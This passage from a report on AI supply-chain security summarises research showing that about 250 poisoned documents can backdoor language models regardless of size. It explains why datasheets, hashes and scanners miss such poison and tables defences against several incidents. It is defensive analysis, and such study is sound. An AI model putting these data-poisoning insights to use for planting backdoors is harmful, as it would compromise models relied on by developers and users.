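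The flaws in Artifactory were different because nobody had known about them, so no inventory could have matched them to a warning in time. HiddenLayer reports that Artifactory 7.161 fixes the flaw that the agents used to reach the internet, so an inventory could now help other companies find any older versions they still have.

### The 250 poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere reported the largest experiment so far on poisoning the initial training of language models. Earlier work had mostly assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger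 models more data, and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size they tested.

The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the 250 documents were about one in 24,000 of the documents in the smallest set and one in a million in the largest. The extra clean data did not dilute the poison enough to protect the larger models. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is what B's publisher used D for.

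The main experiments used a fairly mild backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a certain phrase. A backdoor that hides fraud reports might need a different number of examples. The largest model was small by current standards, so the results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for the most powerful models, but they give good reason to doubt that size alone offers protection.

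A datasheet would not reveal the poison because it describes the dataset as a whole. It gives the sources, the number of documents, the languages and the cleaning methods, and 250 documents in 260 million would not noticeably change any of these. The publisher can answer every question honestly without mentioning the poisoned documents because it doesn't know they are there. The answer to the question about outside contributions does show that an attack is possible, but it is "yes" for almost any dataset collected from the web, so it can't help a developer tell a poisoned dataset from a clean one.

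Hashes and attestations don't help either, because the poison is in the data before the publisher computes the hash. A record of where each document came from would be more useful. Suppose an attacker sends 250 poisoned messages through D's web form, and the publisher reads 50 messages chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned message is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{N}\right)^{50}$$

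where $N$ is the number of messages from which the publisher draws the sample. For all 200,000 messages in D, the chance is 6%. If the publisher had recorded which 4,000 came through the form and sampled only those, it would be 96%. The reader would still have to recognise the message as poisoned, and a genuine-looking complaint with an odd phrase and a wrong label is easy to miss.

After someone finds the poison, people could use lineage records to identify affected models, as with LAION-5B.

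### How often developers report model and data problems

Dramatic attacks are a poor guide to the security issues developers face day to day. In a December 2025 study, Nguyen and colleagues collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub. They read a sample of 753 and counted 1,525 issues, since many posts raised more than one.

| Type of issue | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
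| The project's own software and computers | 945 | 62% |
| Outside packages, services and tools | 339 | 22% |
| Models | 164 | 11% |
| Data | 77 | 5% |

The first row includes 325 compatibility problems, such as a program crashing because it can't read a file. The study counts them because crashes can make a system unavailable, but most people would not call them attacks. Without them, the project's own software accounts for 52% of the issues, models for 14% and data for 6%, so the order stays the same.

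Few of the model and data issues resemble a poisoned D or a backdoored A. The model issues concern harmful outputs and malicious prompts. Of the 77 data issues, 48 concern exposure of private data and the other 29 concern data integrity. By comparison, 201 issues concern the security of outside packages. Poisoning that nobody noticed would not appear in these counts.

Developers also discussed far more fixes for packages than for data. The researchers counted 192 solutions for dependencies and the software supply chain, compared with six solutions of the main kinds for data.

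Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about one in a thousand, linked to a CVE number. Many of the rest describe faults that don't need a CVE. Even so, an inventory connected only to a CVE database will miss a lot of what developers already know.

The study also gives a practical reason to record a model's parent. Base models averaged 2.55 security reports each, compared with 1.69 for derived models. Google's gemma-2b had 80 discussions in total, while one fine-tuned version had three on Hugging Face. The firm might find no warnings on B's page but several on A's, if it knew to look there.

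### File scanning and safer formats

Some attacks have simpler remedies than documentation. A file scanner looks for dangerous commands in a model file and doesn't depend on the publisher's honesty. It is well suited to pickle files. Researchers have found malicious code in pickle files on Hugging Face, according to longform.social. In one discussion in the developer study, people repeatedly warned a publisher about using pickle.

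Scanners make mistakes. In the posts that Nguyen and colleagues read, developers complained that some security tools flagged harmless model files and others missed real problems. A clean scan also can't rule out a backdoor in the weights, because scanners look for commands and a backdoor of this kind is a pattern in the numbers.

A safer format such as Safetensors protects against malicious code in a weights file more reliably than documentation does, because it works regardless of who published the model or what is written in the model card.

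The fake OpenAI model's malicious code was in a separate script, so a safe format for the weights would not have helped anyone who ran the script. Those users needed software that refuses to run code from a downloaded repository, or at least an isolated computer with no passwords on it. Neither scanning nor a safe format for B's weights would have protected the firm from the compromised Ultralytics package.

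The table compares the cases. "Observed" marks something that a source reports. All other entries are inferences.

| Case | Descriptions | AIBOM | Lineage | Hashes and signatures | Attestations | Direct defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI model | No help, because the attacker controlled the page | Finds copies by name; no CVE number to match (observed) | Little help, because a fake can name any parent | Prevent it if users accept only OpenAI's signature | Prevent it if users accept only OpenAI as the signer | Refuse to run downloaded scripts |
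| Malicious pickle files | Could state the format, if honest | Finds copies after a warning | Finds derived models to check | Detect a replaced file, but not a malicious original | No help if the publisher is the attacker | Safetensors; file scanning |
| Ultralytics package | No help | Finds affected versions, including indirect dependencies | Little help | A lock file with hashes keeps out new versions until the next update | May be truthful for a malicious release | Compare the package with its source code; delay updates |
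| Intrusion at Hugging Face | No help; configuration data was part of the attack (observed) | Does not normally cover account permissions | No help | Matched for packages and images afterwards (observed) | No help with the break-in | Process uploads without running their code; limit permissions |
| Substituted image at OpenAI | No help | Misleading unless it includes the hash actually in use | No help | Prevent it if the software requires the original hash or signer | Prevent it if the software requires the original builder | Fix the flaw in Artifactory |
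| 250 poisoned documents | Show that strangers could contribute, but not that they did harm | Finds products that use the dataset, after discovery | Finds affected models, after discovery | No help, because the poison came first | Identify the dataset version, after discovery | Inspect data by source; test the model, with no guarantee of finding the trigger |
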